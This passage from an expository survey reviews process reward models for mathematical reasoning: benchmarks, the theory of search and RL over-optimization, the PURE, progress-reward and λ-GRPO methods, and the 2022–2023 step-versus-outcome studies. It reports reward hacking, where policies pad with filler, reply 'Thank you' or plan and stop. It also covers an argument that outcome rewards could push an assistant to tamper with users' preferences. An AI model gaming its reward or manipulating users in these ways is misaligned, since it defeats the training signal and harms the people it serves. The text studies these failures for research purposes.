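Progress on this test has been slow among PRMs of about 7 billion parameters. In April 2026, Pisano and Navigli still described the January 2025 model as the strongest of its size, and their own version scored only 0.1 points higher. On PRMBench, their version raised the score from 65.5 to 67.5. The highest score in the table, 87.9, belongs to a general reasoning model from 2024. Many later models are stronger, so that score is not necessarily a ceiling.

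### Why error detection is not enough

ProcessBench and PRMBench both use solutions that were neither selected for high evaluator scores nor written by models trained to get them. The solutions in ProcessBench are ordinary model outputs, and those in PRMBench contain errors that GPT-4o was instructed to insert. Search and training, however, favor solutions that the evaluator scores highly. If an evaluator gave high scores to only 2% of flawed solutions, it would do very well on a benchmark. But among 100 flawed solutions to one hard problem, the chance that at least one gets a high score is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or 87%, assuming independent scores, and best-of-N would select such a solution. Reinforcement learning can go further and make such solutions common.

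ProcessBench solutions are short, averaging between five and nine steps in each part of the benchmark, and the test covers each solution only up to its first mistake. Models trained to reason at length often make a mistake, then go back and correct it. An evaluator that flags the mistake and scores every later step low can get a perfect score on ProcessBench and still cause a search to discard a solution that the model was about to correct.

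Gan and colleagues tested the same evaluators on error detection, beam search and reinforcement learning, so their results show how far the three tests agree. The search column gives average accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, with four beams and eight continuations per beam. The last column gives the policy's average accuracy on six benchmarks after training that used the PRM only on questions where every sampled answer was wrong.

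| Evaluator | ProcessBench F1 | Beam search | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and colleagues, human labels only | 58.3 | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| Gan and colleagues, outcome labels only | 56.2 | 69.5 | 61.6 |
| Gan and colleagues, both | 65.8 | 72.2 | 65.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 7B | 73.5 | 64.8 | 63.3 |

The evaluator with the best ProcessBench F1 came third of four in search and second in training, so a developer who chose by that score would not have picked the best one for either use. The evaluator trained only on human labels detected errors slightly better than the one trained only on outcome labels, but its search accuracy was almost ten points lower. The policy scored 59.2 before training and 63.0 after ordinary GRPO without a PRM, and training with two of the four evaluators gave worse results than that. The evaluators differ in base model and amount of data as well as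 in labels, and the comparison comes from one team testing its own method.

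## What theory predicts for search and for reinforcement learning

Search and reinforcement learning both favor high scores, so they also favor prefixes that the PRM has overrated. Several theoretical results address when overrating does harm, which step rewards make it more likely, and whether training needs step rewards at all.

### Search favours overrated prefixes

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse a greedy search, which keeps only the highest-scoring prefix after each step. They call a prefix viable if at least one continuation of it reaches the correct answer. A viable prefix may contain an error, as the one that ends "$100 = 4 \times 24$" does. They split the PRM's score for a prefix into three parts:

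$$\hat V = V + \beta + \varepsilon$$

Here $V$ is the true value of the prefix, $\beta$ is a bounded bias, and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, drawn independently for each candidate. Joo and Klabjan assume that neither the bound on the bias nor the noise grows as the solution gets longer, since early steps are the hardest to judge. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so the analysis fits a PRM's raw internal scores better than probabilities between 0 and 1.

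Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, there is no bias, and one viable prefix has a true score 1 higher than each of its non-viable rivals. Against a single rival, the difference between the two noise terms has a standard deviation of about 1.41, and the rival comes out ahead 24% of the time. With more rivals, the search needs only one of them to be lucky:

| Non-viable rivals | Chance that one of them wins | Minimum that the theorem guarantees |
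|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 10% |
| 3 | 45% | 22% |
| 7 | 61% | 35% |

The last column comes from Joo and Klabjan's general bound. With $n$ viable and $m$ non-viable candidates, they prove that for any number $\lambda$,

$$\Pr(\text{wrong pick}) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{n}\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma + \lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{m}\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\Gamma$ is the largest lead that any viable prefix has over any non-viable one before noise. The proof imagines a cut-off score. The first factor is the chance that no viable prefix gets more than $\lambda$ of help from noise, and the bracket is the chance that at least one non-viable prefix gets enough help to overtake them all. The bound is loose, as the table shows, but it makes clear that the risk depends on the lead relative to the noise, $\Gamma/\sigma$.

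The percentages in the table rise because each row adds rivals but keeps a single viable prefix. A larger sample from the same policy would normally contain more of both. With two viable prefixes and fourteen rivals, the chance of a wrong pick is 56%, compared with 61% for one against seven. In this simple case, more sampling always helps on average, because a higher top score is stronger evidence that the prefix is viable. Joo and Klabjan warn that wider sampling also gives non-viable prefixes more chances to get the top score. This matters most when a biased PRM scores some bad prefixes above the viable ones, because a larger sample is more likely to contain such a prefix. A PRM that reliably overrates one type of bad step is therefore more dangerous in a wide search than one that is merely noisy.

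Greedy search is more likely to fail as depth grows because it cannot recover from choosing a non-viable prefix, which by definition has no continuation that reaches the right answer. If it keeps a viable prefix with probability 0.95 at each step, the chance that it still has one after 20 steps is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Joo and Klabjan prove a general version, in which the minimum risk at each step sets an upper limit on the chance of still having a viable prefix at the end. Their result shows that risk accumulates over steps, not that a late choice is riskier than an early one. If anything, the assumption that noise never grows with depth suggests that later choices are less risky.

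Errors also compound without a search. A policy that writes 20 steps unaided and leaves the viable set 10% of the time at each step stays on a viable path only 12% of the time. A search that cuts the loss to 5% per step would roughly triple that chance. The theorem fits less well when a model can detect a mistake and start again, because such a model can reach the right answer from almost any prefix if it has room to write, so very few picks are irreversible.

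Beam search lowers the risk by keeping more than one prefix. In the example with seven rivals, a beam that keeps two prefixes loses the viable one only if at least two rivals outscore it by chance, which happens 41% of the time.

Independence is the most doubtful assumption for a beam. If five candidates express the same flawed idea in different words, a PRM that overrates one will probably overrate them all, and they can fill the beam together. Joo and Klabjan handle this with a separate model in which similar prefixes have similar errors. Under that model they choose the set $S$ of prefixes that maximizes

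$$\sum_{i \in S} s_i \;-\; B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j \in S} K_{ij}}$$

where $s_i$ is a PRM score, $K_{ij}$ measures the similarity of two prefixes (1 if they are identical), and $B$ limits how large the errors can be. They prove that the second term is the largest total error the PRM could make on the set, so the whole expression is a worst-case estimate of the set's true value.

For example, three prefixes might have scores of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80, with $B = 0.5$. The first two are near copies, with a similarity of 0.95, while the third has a similarity of 0.10 to each. After subtracting the penalty for similarity, the first and second together score $1.78 - 0.99 = 0.79$, and the first and third score $1.70 - 0.74 = 0.96$, so the rule keeps the first and third. In Joo and Klabjan's tests, the rule usually did better than ordinary PRM-guided beam search.

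### Adding up step scores pays for padding

Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later rewards. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (*Stop Summation*, 2025) argue that this sum is the main cause of reward hacking in training with PRMs. Trace A from earlier has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. If the policy inserts three filler steps that score 0.95 each before the error, the sum rises from 1.8 to 4.65, although the solution is no better. The mean also rises, from 0.6 to about 0.78, but the minimum stays at 0.1.

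Subtracting an average score does not remove the incentive to write filler, because filler that scores above the average still earns a positive reward. Filler is also easy to write, since a policy can restate the question or announce a plan even if it can't solve the problem.

Cheng and colleagues show the effect on a nine-step response from their training. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six attempt it. Their PRM gives positive scores to steps it accepts and negative scores to steps it rejects. The table shows the credit each step receives under the ordinary sum and under their alternative, before subtracting any baseline.

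| Step | PRM score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Under the sum, the three planning steps become more likely and all six solution steps become less likely, including two that the PRM scored well. Over many responses, this teaches the policy to plan and then stop. Under the alternative, every step becomes somewhat less likely, and step 5, where the first error occurs, is pushed down the most.

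Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with a minimum. If the lowest score $r_w$ falls at step $w$, the return for step $t$ of an $n$-step response is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

When the return is the minimum step score, every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one receives that score. Later steps receive nothing because they cannot change the minimum. The return also stays within the range of a single step's score however long the response is, which Cheng and colleagues expect to make training more stable.

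To implement this, they leave the summing code alone and change the rewards that go into it:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

Steps with lower scores get more weight. As the temperature $T$ approaches 0, the worst step gets all the weight, so the sum of the new rewards from step $t$ onward equals $G_t$. At $T = 1$, the value in the table above, the padding in trace A still raises the total reward from 0.46 to 0.66. At $T = 0.1$, the value Cheng and colleagues use in training, the padding leaves the total at about 0.10.

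The minimum is also flawed because it rewards saying little. One harmless sentence that scores 0.95 beats a valid ten-step proof whose least certain step scores 0.8. Cheng and colleagues saw policies drift to replies such as "Thank you", or to empty replies. When a PRM reads from left to right, its score for such a sentence can't reflect the fact that no solution follows. Cheng and colleagues propose adding a reward for correct final answers on some of the questions.

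The baseline can reintroduce a length bias. Suppose two responses both have transformed rewards that total 0.6, one over two steps and the other over six, and training subtracts an average of 0.1 for each step. The first step then gets a credit of 0.4 in the short response and 0 in the long one. Cheng and colleagues found that this type of baseline taught the policy to put its whole solution into a single step, which leaves no separate steps to score. They therefore compute the baseline over tokens and divide by a fixed maximum length.

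The minimum also reflects only the worst flaw, so a policy that corrects a lesser error gets no reward for it until the worst one is gone. The rule also requires correctness scores, because success scores can start low even in a perfect solution. PURE's PRM gives correctness scores, since Cheng and colleagues trained it on PRM800K.

### Rewarding progress under a second policy

Another way to avoid rewarding padding is to reward each step for how much it changes the chance of success. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, start from a weakness of success scores in search. Suppose a beam holds two prefixes, with success chances of 0.60 and 0.30. From the first, the policy samples steps that lead to chances of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.70. From the second, it samples steps that lead to 0.50, 0.35 and 0.25. A beam of width two that ranks by success score keeps 0.70 and 0.55,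 so it retains a step that lowered the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55 and discards one that raised it from 0.30 to 0.50.

Taken alone, the prefix at 0.55 is still a better choice than the one at 0.50. The argument for choosing the one at 0.50 is variety, since a beam that keeps only descendants of one prefix has no alternative if that approach fails.

Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a separate policy, which they call the prover. Let $Q^\mu$ be the chance that the prover $\mu$ reaches the correct answer from a given prefix. The process advantage of step $s_t$ is the difference that the step makes to this chance:

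$$A^\mu_t = Q^\mu(x, s_1, \dots, s_t) - Q^\mu(x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

This is the advantage as defined earlier, with the prover in place of the policy, because the prover's average over its possible next steps is simply its chance of success before the step. For both search and training, they add this quantity to the policy's own chance of success $Q^\pi$, with a weight $\alpha$:

$$Q^\pi_t + \alpha A^\mu_t$$

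In the beam example, if the prover's progress matched the policy's and $\alpha$ were 0.5, the step that led to 0.50 would score 0.60 and the step that led to 0.55 would score 0.525, so the beam would keep one descendant of each prefix.

The prover has to differ from the policy. If they are the same, the policy's progress is $Q^\pi$ minus a term that depends only on the prefix. That term changes the credit of every possible next step equally, so it has no effect on the average policy gradient. The remaining credit is $(1+\alpha)Q^\pi$, which pushes the policy in the same direction as the final-answer reward.

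One convenient family of provers is best-of-$K$, in which the base policy makes $K$ attempts and succeeds if at least one is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the prover succeeds with probability $1 - (1-q)^K$. The table shows how the measured progress changes when a step raises $q$ from 0.1 to 0.2.

| Prover | Success before the step | Success after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
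| The base policy | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Best of 8 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

With best-of-4 as the prover, the step looks more than twice as valuable. With best-of-32, it makes almost no difference, because that prover nearly always succeeds from either prefix. A very strong prover can solve the problem regardless of what the policy wrote, so it gives good and bad steps almost the same credit. A very weak prover fails so often that even a good step produces little measured progress. If a step raises its chance of success from 0.001 to 0.002, the chance has doubled, but the increase is too small to guide search or training.

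The right prover strength also depends on the question. If a step raises the base policy's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.9, a best-of-4 prover measures a gain of less than 0.002. A best-of-$K$ prover ranks the possible steps from any one prefix in the same order as the base policy does, but it gives more weight to steps from hard prefixes. Only a prover with different abilities can reverse the order of two steps.

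The 2025 conference version of *Rewarding Progress* states the requirement as a lower bound on how much one small update improves the policy:

$$\text{improvement} \;\ge\; c\left(\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(A^\mu)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[A^\mu A^\pi\big]\right)$$

The variance term measures how well the prover separates the steps that the policy might take. The product term measures agreement between the prover and the policy, and it is negative if the prover tends to favour steps from which the policy does worse. If the policy chooses with equal probability between a step that gives it a 0.1 chance of success and one that gives it a 0.2 chance, the expression in brackets is 0.005 with the base policy as prover, about 0.021 with best-of-4 and about 0.001 with best-of-32.

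The bound does not require the prover to be better at solving problems than the policy. A weak prover that succeeds 60% of the time after one step and 20% after another can guide a policy that succeeds 90% of the time after either. The proof assumes exact values for both advantages and a policy that stores separate probabilities for every prefix. In practice, a trained PRM supplies only estimates, and a language model's parameters affect many prefixes at once. The theorem therefore supports choosing a prover of middling ability but does not predict the size of the gain.

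### When progress rewards cancel out

Progress rewards resemble a much older idea called potential-based reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a designer can assign a number to every state and add the change in that number to the reward at each step without altering which policy is best. For a fixed starting point and no discounting, the reason is that everything in the middle cancels:

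$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^\mu_t = R - Q^\mu(x)$$

$R$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and $Q^\mu(x)$ is the prover's chance of success from the question alone. Suppose that chance starts at 0.34, rises to 0.59 after the first step, stays at 0.59 after the second, which only restates the problem, and reaches 1.00 after the third. Each step's reward is the change in the chance of success, so the rewards are 0.25, 0 and 0.41. Repeating the restatement would add no reward. The total is $R - Q^\mu(x)$, which is 0.66 for this and any other correct solution to the question, and −0.34 for any wrong one.

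If training credits each step with the sum of the progress rewards from that step onward, the credit equals $R$ minus the prover's chance of success before the step. That chance does not depend on which step the policy chooses, so the average update again has the same direction as with the final-answer reward. The progress rewards can speed up learning by making updates less noisy, but they do not change what the policy ultimately learns to prefer.

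Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step with $Q^\pi_t + \alpha A^\mu_t$, which includes that step's progress but not the progress of later steps. Their objective also takes prefixes from the previous version of the policy, so it ignores how a choice affects later prefixes. With only one progress term per step, the progress terms do not cancel, and the guarantee from reward shaping does not carry over.

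Adding the prover's progress to the credit can make training favour a worse step. Suppose one step gives the policy a 0.95 chance of success and no progress under the prover, while another gives a 0.90 chance and progress of 0.1. With $\alpha = 5$, the value Setlur and colleagues used to train their smaller model, the credits are 0.95 and 1.40, so training favours the second step even though it is less likely to succeed. The method helps on hard questions. If the policy almost never succeeds, $Q^\pi$ is close to 0 after every step and final answers give almost no guidance, but a suitable prover can still show which early steps are promising. This signal helps the current policy explore, although the method loses a guarantee about the best policy.

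Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, for any fixed prover, the policy with the highest advantage summed over its steps is also the best policy for the original reward. If a PRM only approximates the advantage, the loss in reward depends on the size of the PRM's errors and on whether its training data cover the steps that the policy will take.

They also prove that the result fails for success scores, by constructing a problem in which the policy that maximizes the sum of these scores falls short of the best policy by at least a third of the maximum reward. In a simpler case, one route earns 0.6 at its first step and nothing at its second, and another earns nothing at first and then 0.4. The success score, here the expected future reward, is 0.6 and then 0 along the first route, and 0.4 at both steps along the second. The sums are 0.6 and 0.8, so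 the worse route gets the higher total because its reward is counted at both steps.

In mathematics, where the only true reward comes with the final answer, the same double counting rewards padding. Each step that makes no progress from a prefix with a 0.9 chance of success adds another 0.9 to the total reward. When Setlur and colleagues added the prover's success score to the reward instead of the prover's progress, their policy learned to begin its answers with an instruction to rephrase the problem.

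### The case that final answers are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's main theorem challenges the usual reason for collecting step labels, that a single final reward contains too little information about the steps. Suppose the total reward of a trace is the sum of hidden rewards for its steps. A learner that sees only the totals can still work out the step rewards if steps recur in different combinations. For example, if a trace made up of steps $a$ and $b$ totals 1, one made up of $b$ and $c$ totals 1, and one made up of $a$ and $c$ totals 0, then $b$ must be worth 1 and $a$ and $c$ must each be worth 0.

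Their method does this by regression. It looks for the step-reward function $\hat r$ whose sums best match the observed totals:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{\text{traces}} \left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R\right)^2$$

In this notation $s_h$ is the situation at step $h$, $a_h$ is the step taken there, and $H$ is the number of steps. They prove that, with high probability, the error in the estimated value of a policy $\pi$ is at most of the order of

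$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of traces, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which $\pi$ takes some step in some situation more often than the policy that produced the data.

The theorem requires the data to cover only individual steps, as measured by $C$, even though the rewards belong to whole traces. Suppose a task has 20 two-way choices, and the situation at each point is just the number of choices made so far. If the data come from random choices and the new policy always picks the same option, it takes each step twice as often as the data do, so $C = 2$. But it produces its one complete trace $2^{20}$ times as often, which is more than a million. Standard methods that learn from step rewards also require coverage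 of individual steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that any practical advantage of step labels probably comes from shortcomings in current algorithms rather than a lack of information in the outcomes.

The argument is much weaker for language models, for a reason that Jia, Rakhlin and Xie mention themselves. When text is generated token by token, the situation is the entire prefix. Two solutions that differ in their first line never reach the same situation again, so covering the last step means covering the whole trace, and $C$ becomes as large as the number it was meant to replace. Outcome labels and step labels are still comparable under the theorem, but it no longer guarantees that either will work with a realistic amount of data. In practice, models generalize between similar prefixes, which this coverage measure does not capture.

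The theorem also allows for a large gap in efficiency. Because of the factor $H^{3/2}$, the number of traces needed to keep the bound fixed grows as $H^3$, which is 8,000 for 20 steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie treat factors of this size as secondary and leave their removal to later work, but such factors would matter to someone paying for data. They also assume a fixed dataset and leave open the case where the policy generates new data as it learns, which is how most reinforcement learning for reasoning works.

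The most important assumption for PRMs is that the outcome equals the sum of the true step rewards. This assumption often fails when the aim is valid reasoning, as the high rates of trace error on ProcessBench's harder problems show. A model fitted to final answers by regression would learn how steps contribute to correct answers, but no amount of such data would reveal errors that leave the answer unchanged.

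Sullivan and Koller (2025) reach a similar conclusion from the training algorithm itself in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*. GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage, but solutions in a group often begin with the same words. In the earlier group of four, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct solution has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others has about −0.58. If the correct solution and one wrong one share their opening, the update for that opening combines both advantages, $1.73 - 0.58 = 1.15$.

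Suppose a PRM scores a shared opening by the average result of the solutions that contain it, which here is 0.5. With a group mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, the opening gets an advantage of 0.58 in each of the two solutions. The total is again 1.15, allowing for rounding. Sullivan and Koller prove that this equality holds for every shared segment, so GRPO with final-answer rewards makes the same update as GRPO with this implicit PRM. This PRM is the rollout estimate described earlier, with the other members of the group serving as the rollouts.

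The proof assumes that the loss averages over all tokens in the group and that the policy makes one update per batch. The result is trivial unless some solutions in a group share an opening. In a training run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, only 12 of 6,700 groups of six solutions lacked the necessary overlap, and overlap increased as training went on. However, a group meets this condition if just two of its solutions agree for one word longer than the others. Once a solution diverges from the rest, all its remaining tokens receive the plain final-answer reward.

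Sullivan and Koller use the equivalence to argue that GRPO has a flaw. In one of their examples, three of six solutions share an opening. One of the three receives a reward of 1, the highest in the group, and the other two receive 0. The average reward is 0.33 for solutions with this opening and 0.42 for the whole group, so training makes the opening less likely, and the best solution with it. This effect is three times as strong because the opening appears three times. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides the loss on each shared segment by the number of solutions that contain it.

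They tested this on a toy task in which a small model chooses a path down a four-level binary tree. In one setting, the best path had a reward of 1, all other paths with the same first move had a reward of −1, and the rest had a reward of 0.7. By the end of training, the model trained with ordinary GRPO never took the best path, while the one trained with λ-GRPO took it 75% of the time. On five mathematics benchmarks, λ-GRPO raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 53.9% to 57.4% in one configuration and from 48.4% to 55.8% in another. A smaller Llama model gained less than two points in one case and lost slightly in another.

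It is debatable whether the original weighting is a flaw. Counting every sampled solution once makes the average update match the expected reward, so λ-GRPO changes the objective to protect rare but promising continuations. The tree also shows a general limit of success scores. For a policy that moves at random, the first move towards the best path is poor, with an average reward of −0.75. The move is good only for a policy that is already likely to follow the rest of that path.

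A trained PRM can add information that GRPO's implicit PRM lacks, although Sullivan and Koller suggest that the implicit PRM reduces the need for costly explicit ones. The equivalence describes an update that GRPO was already making and adds no information to it. The implicit PRM uses only the final answers of the current group, often from two or three solutions per segment, and it starts afresh with each question. A trained PRM can apply what it learned from other questions to a step that no other solution in the group contains. If people or a formal checker supplied its labels, it can also penalize an invalid step in a solution whose final answer is correct, which the implicit PRM cannot detect.

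## Experiments comparing step feedback with final-answer feedback

A 2022 DeepMind study and a 2023 OpenAI study made the first careful comparisons of step labels with final-answer labels on written reasoning. Their models are now far out of date, but later work still uses their measures and one of their datasets. The two results seem at first to conflict, since the DeepMind study found almost no difference in final-answer accuracy and the OpenAI study found a clear advantage for step labels.

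### Grade-school problems, 2022

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways. The version that relied most on outcomes started from a prompt with five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and learned to imitate those that reached the right answer, repeating this for up to five rounds. The simplest process-based version learned to imitate the solutions that people had written for the dataset. Other versions added a reward model, which chose among 96 solutions at test time and in some cases also picked the solutions or steps to imitate during training.

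A program can check final answers, but human readers are needed to measure trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose solutions contain a wrong step. For each of ten models, raters read solutions to 200 problems that the model had answered correctly and marked any wrong step. The team measured this because wrong answers are easy to filter out, whereas bad reasoning behind a right answer goes unnoticed. In one solution about face masks, the model wrote "there are 2 days in a day" and still arrived at the correct total of 12.

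| What the model learned to imitate | Choice at test time | Trace error (range), % | Final-answer error, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own right-answer solutions | Majority vote | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) | 23.5 |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) | 22.3 |
| Its own right-answer solutions | ORM | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) | 16.6 |
| Human solutions | ORM | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) | 14.8 |
| Human solutions | PRM | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) | 14.1 |
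| Human solutions, then its own right-answer solutions | ORM | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) | 14.2 |
| Its own solutions that an ORM ranked first | ORM | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) | 13.8 |
| Human solutions, then those an ORM ranked first | ORM | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) | 12.7 |
| Human solutions, then steps a PRM ranked first | PRM | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) | 12.9 |

Without a reward model, process-based and outcome-based training gave nearly the same final-answer error, 22.3% and 23.5%. Outcome-based training required people to write only a few tokens of answer per question instead of a full solution. Trace error differed much more. Uesato and colleagues report 12.4% at best for models trained directly on final answers and 3.8% for their best process-based method.

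That summary fits only the models that were never trained on human solutions. A model trained on human solutions and then on final answers reached 3.7% when an ORM chose among its outputs. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the initial training on human solutions, and less from feedback on the model's own steps.

The ranges in the table show how far the raters disagreed. The low end includes only traces in which both raters marked an error, and the high end includes those in which either did. The raters agreed on 87% of traces, but most traces were sound, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34, which implies chance agreement of about 80%.

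With 200 traces per model, 12.4% is about 25 flawed traces and 3.8% is about eight. The choice of problems is unlikely to explain a difference that large, although a stricter or more lenient pair of raters could change both figures considerably. The difference between 3.4% and 3.8% is less than one trace.

### An outcome evaluator that checks steps

This study comes closest to comparing a PRM and an ORM directly when it has each choose among solutions from the same model. The PRM's choices had lower trace error (3.5% against 4.4%) and lower final-answer error (14.1% against 14.8%), but both gaps are small. Because the PRM had only 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to learn from, the team started its training from the finished ORM, so the two evaluators were closely related.

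Another reason for the close result was that, on solutions people had marked step by step, the ORM's predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time but with outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time.

This pattern is partly unavoidable, because the valid steps before a first error have negative outcome labels, and no evaluator can foresee the error from those steps. But Uesato and colleagues found the same pattern at the last step, where the two labels differ only if a flawed trace has reached the right answer. They suspect that recognizing a valid step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally, so it learns to predict answers by checking steps.

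This would explain why training against the ORM also improved the reasoning. Trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when the model imitated the solutions that the ORM ranked first instead of every solution with a right answer. The study's lowest trace error, 3.4%, also came from training against an ORM.

The paper warns that the effect may depend on the domain, because in grade-school arithmetic a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. Results from ProcessBench support this warning. On its hardest problems, about half of the solutions with correct final answers contain a wrong step (the trace error), so training an outcome reward model (ORM) on such problems would do less to teach it to check steps.

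### PRM800K and harder problems, 2023

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, the harder MATH benchmark and roughly eighty times as many step labels. They collected these labels, released as PRM800K, in two phases. In the first, which produced about 5% of the data, labelers judged several alternative next steps at each point and could write their own if all were bad. This was slow and repetitive, so in the second phase labelers read whole solutions.

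The second phase ran in ten rounds. In each round, the current PRM ranked many solutions per problem, and labelers received the highest-ranked ones with a wrong final answer, which the team called convincing wrong answers. Unless the automatic grader had made a mistake, the PRM had misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions, so labels on them were more useful for training than labels on obvious blunders. The filtered dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Only 14% of all the solutions collected end correctly, although 73% of the labeled steps are correct.

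Labelers stopped at the first error for two reasons. First, this kept the comparison simple. Step labels and a reliable outcome label carry the same information about a correct solution, and for a flawed one the step labels add only the location of the first error. Labels on later steps would have given the process reward model a further advantage. Second, stopping there kept the effort similar for both kinds of label, because when there is no answer to check, a person can judge a solution only by looking for its first mistake.

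The generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. The PRM chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, the ORM for 72.4% and the majority vote for 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's choices became slightly worse with more solutions, as theory predicts for an evaluator that overrates certain errors, but the PRM's choices did not.

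These figures do not isolate the effect of the labels. The ORM trained on 100 random solutions per problem, an order of magnitude more data than PRM800K, while the PRM's data consisted mostly of selected failures. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a cleaner experiment with small models, which had used about 200 times less computing power in pretraining. Every evaluator saw the same solutions, and only the labels differed:

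- The large PRM, standing in for human labelers, marked the steps up to the first error.
- The large PRM gave each solution a single label, positive only if it accepted every step.
- A program checked the final answer.

The evaluator trained on step labels was best at choosing solutions at every dataset size, and the one trained on the large PRM's single label per solution beat the one trained on the answer check. The gap between the first two measures the value of knowing where the error is. The gap between the last two arises because an answer check marks flawed solutions as correct when they happen to reach the right answer. This is the strongest evidence in either study that step labels make a better evaluator. However, the large PRM was itself trained on human step labels, so the experiment measures how well a small model learns from a large PRM, and training the small model directly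 on human labels could give different results.

The team also used the small models to test whether it helps to label convincing wrong answers. A weak PRM scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Four fifths of the training set were the wrong-answer solutions it rated highest, and the rest were the highest-rated of the remaining solutions. From fitted trend lines, the team estimated that this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labeling random solutions. The model trained on the largest selected dataset performed slightly below the trend line. The team also tried retraining the weak PRM during collection, but this was unstable and brought no gain.

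The team tested the large PRM on recent exams that the base model could not have seen in pretraining, to check that the PRM had not merely adapted to MATH. Each evaluator chose among 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
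| AMC 10/12 (mathematics contests) | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The ORM did worse than a simple vote on all three AP exams, so its overall lead over voting comes entirely from the contests. The PRM beat the ORM on the contests by only about four percentage points, or three questions.

In all of these experiments, Lightman and colleagues kept the generator fixed instead of training it with reinforcement learning. The 78.2% therefore measures how well the PRM selects among solutions. The experiments don't show what a policy would learn if it were rewarded with the PRM's scores.

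Lightman and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict with the earlier DeepMind study to scale. In their small experiment, an evaluator trained on few step labels did about as well as one trained on many outcome labels, and the DeepMind study had made roughly that comparison. This explanation is plausible, but their problems were also harder, which probably made the ORM's labels less reliable.

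### The alignment argument

Both papers also argued that step feedback is safer. A model rewarded for outcomes will adopt whatever strategies work, including ones that people cannot understand. If people approve each step, the reward favours steps they understand. Lightman and colleagues write that step feedback "directly rewards an aligned chain-of-thought", whereas an outcome is only a proxy for good behaviour that a model may learn to exploit.

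Uesato and colleagues also argue that step feedback removes an incentive to tamper with users' preferences. An assistant rewarded for a user's overall satisfaction could raise its reward by steering the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action by itself, a later change in the user's preferences does not affect the reward for the action that caused it. Training then does not favour the action for causing that change, although the assistant could still take it.

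Safety methods often reduce performance, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. Because the PRM also selected more correct answers, Lightman and colleagues concluded that step feedback has a negative alignment tax. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), qualified this conclusion with "at least in the math domain".

The experiments only partly support this argument. Trace error measures whether people endorse the reasoning, and the DeepMind results show that training on right answers alone can leave a good deal of reasoning that people reject. But the ORM produced equally sound traces without any human judgment of steps, which weakens the case for needing such judgments. The experiments didn't test tampering, and arithmetic problems give the model no opportunity for it. Uesato and colleagues also caution that a written trace may not match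 the computation inside the model, so people can approve the text without approving the process that produced the answer.

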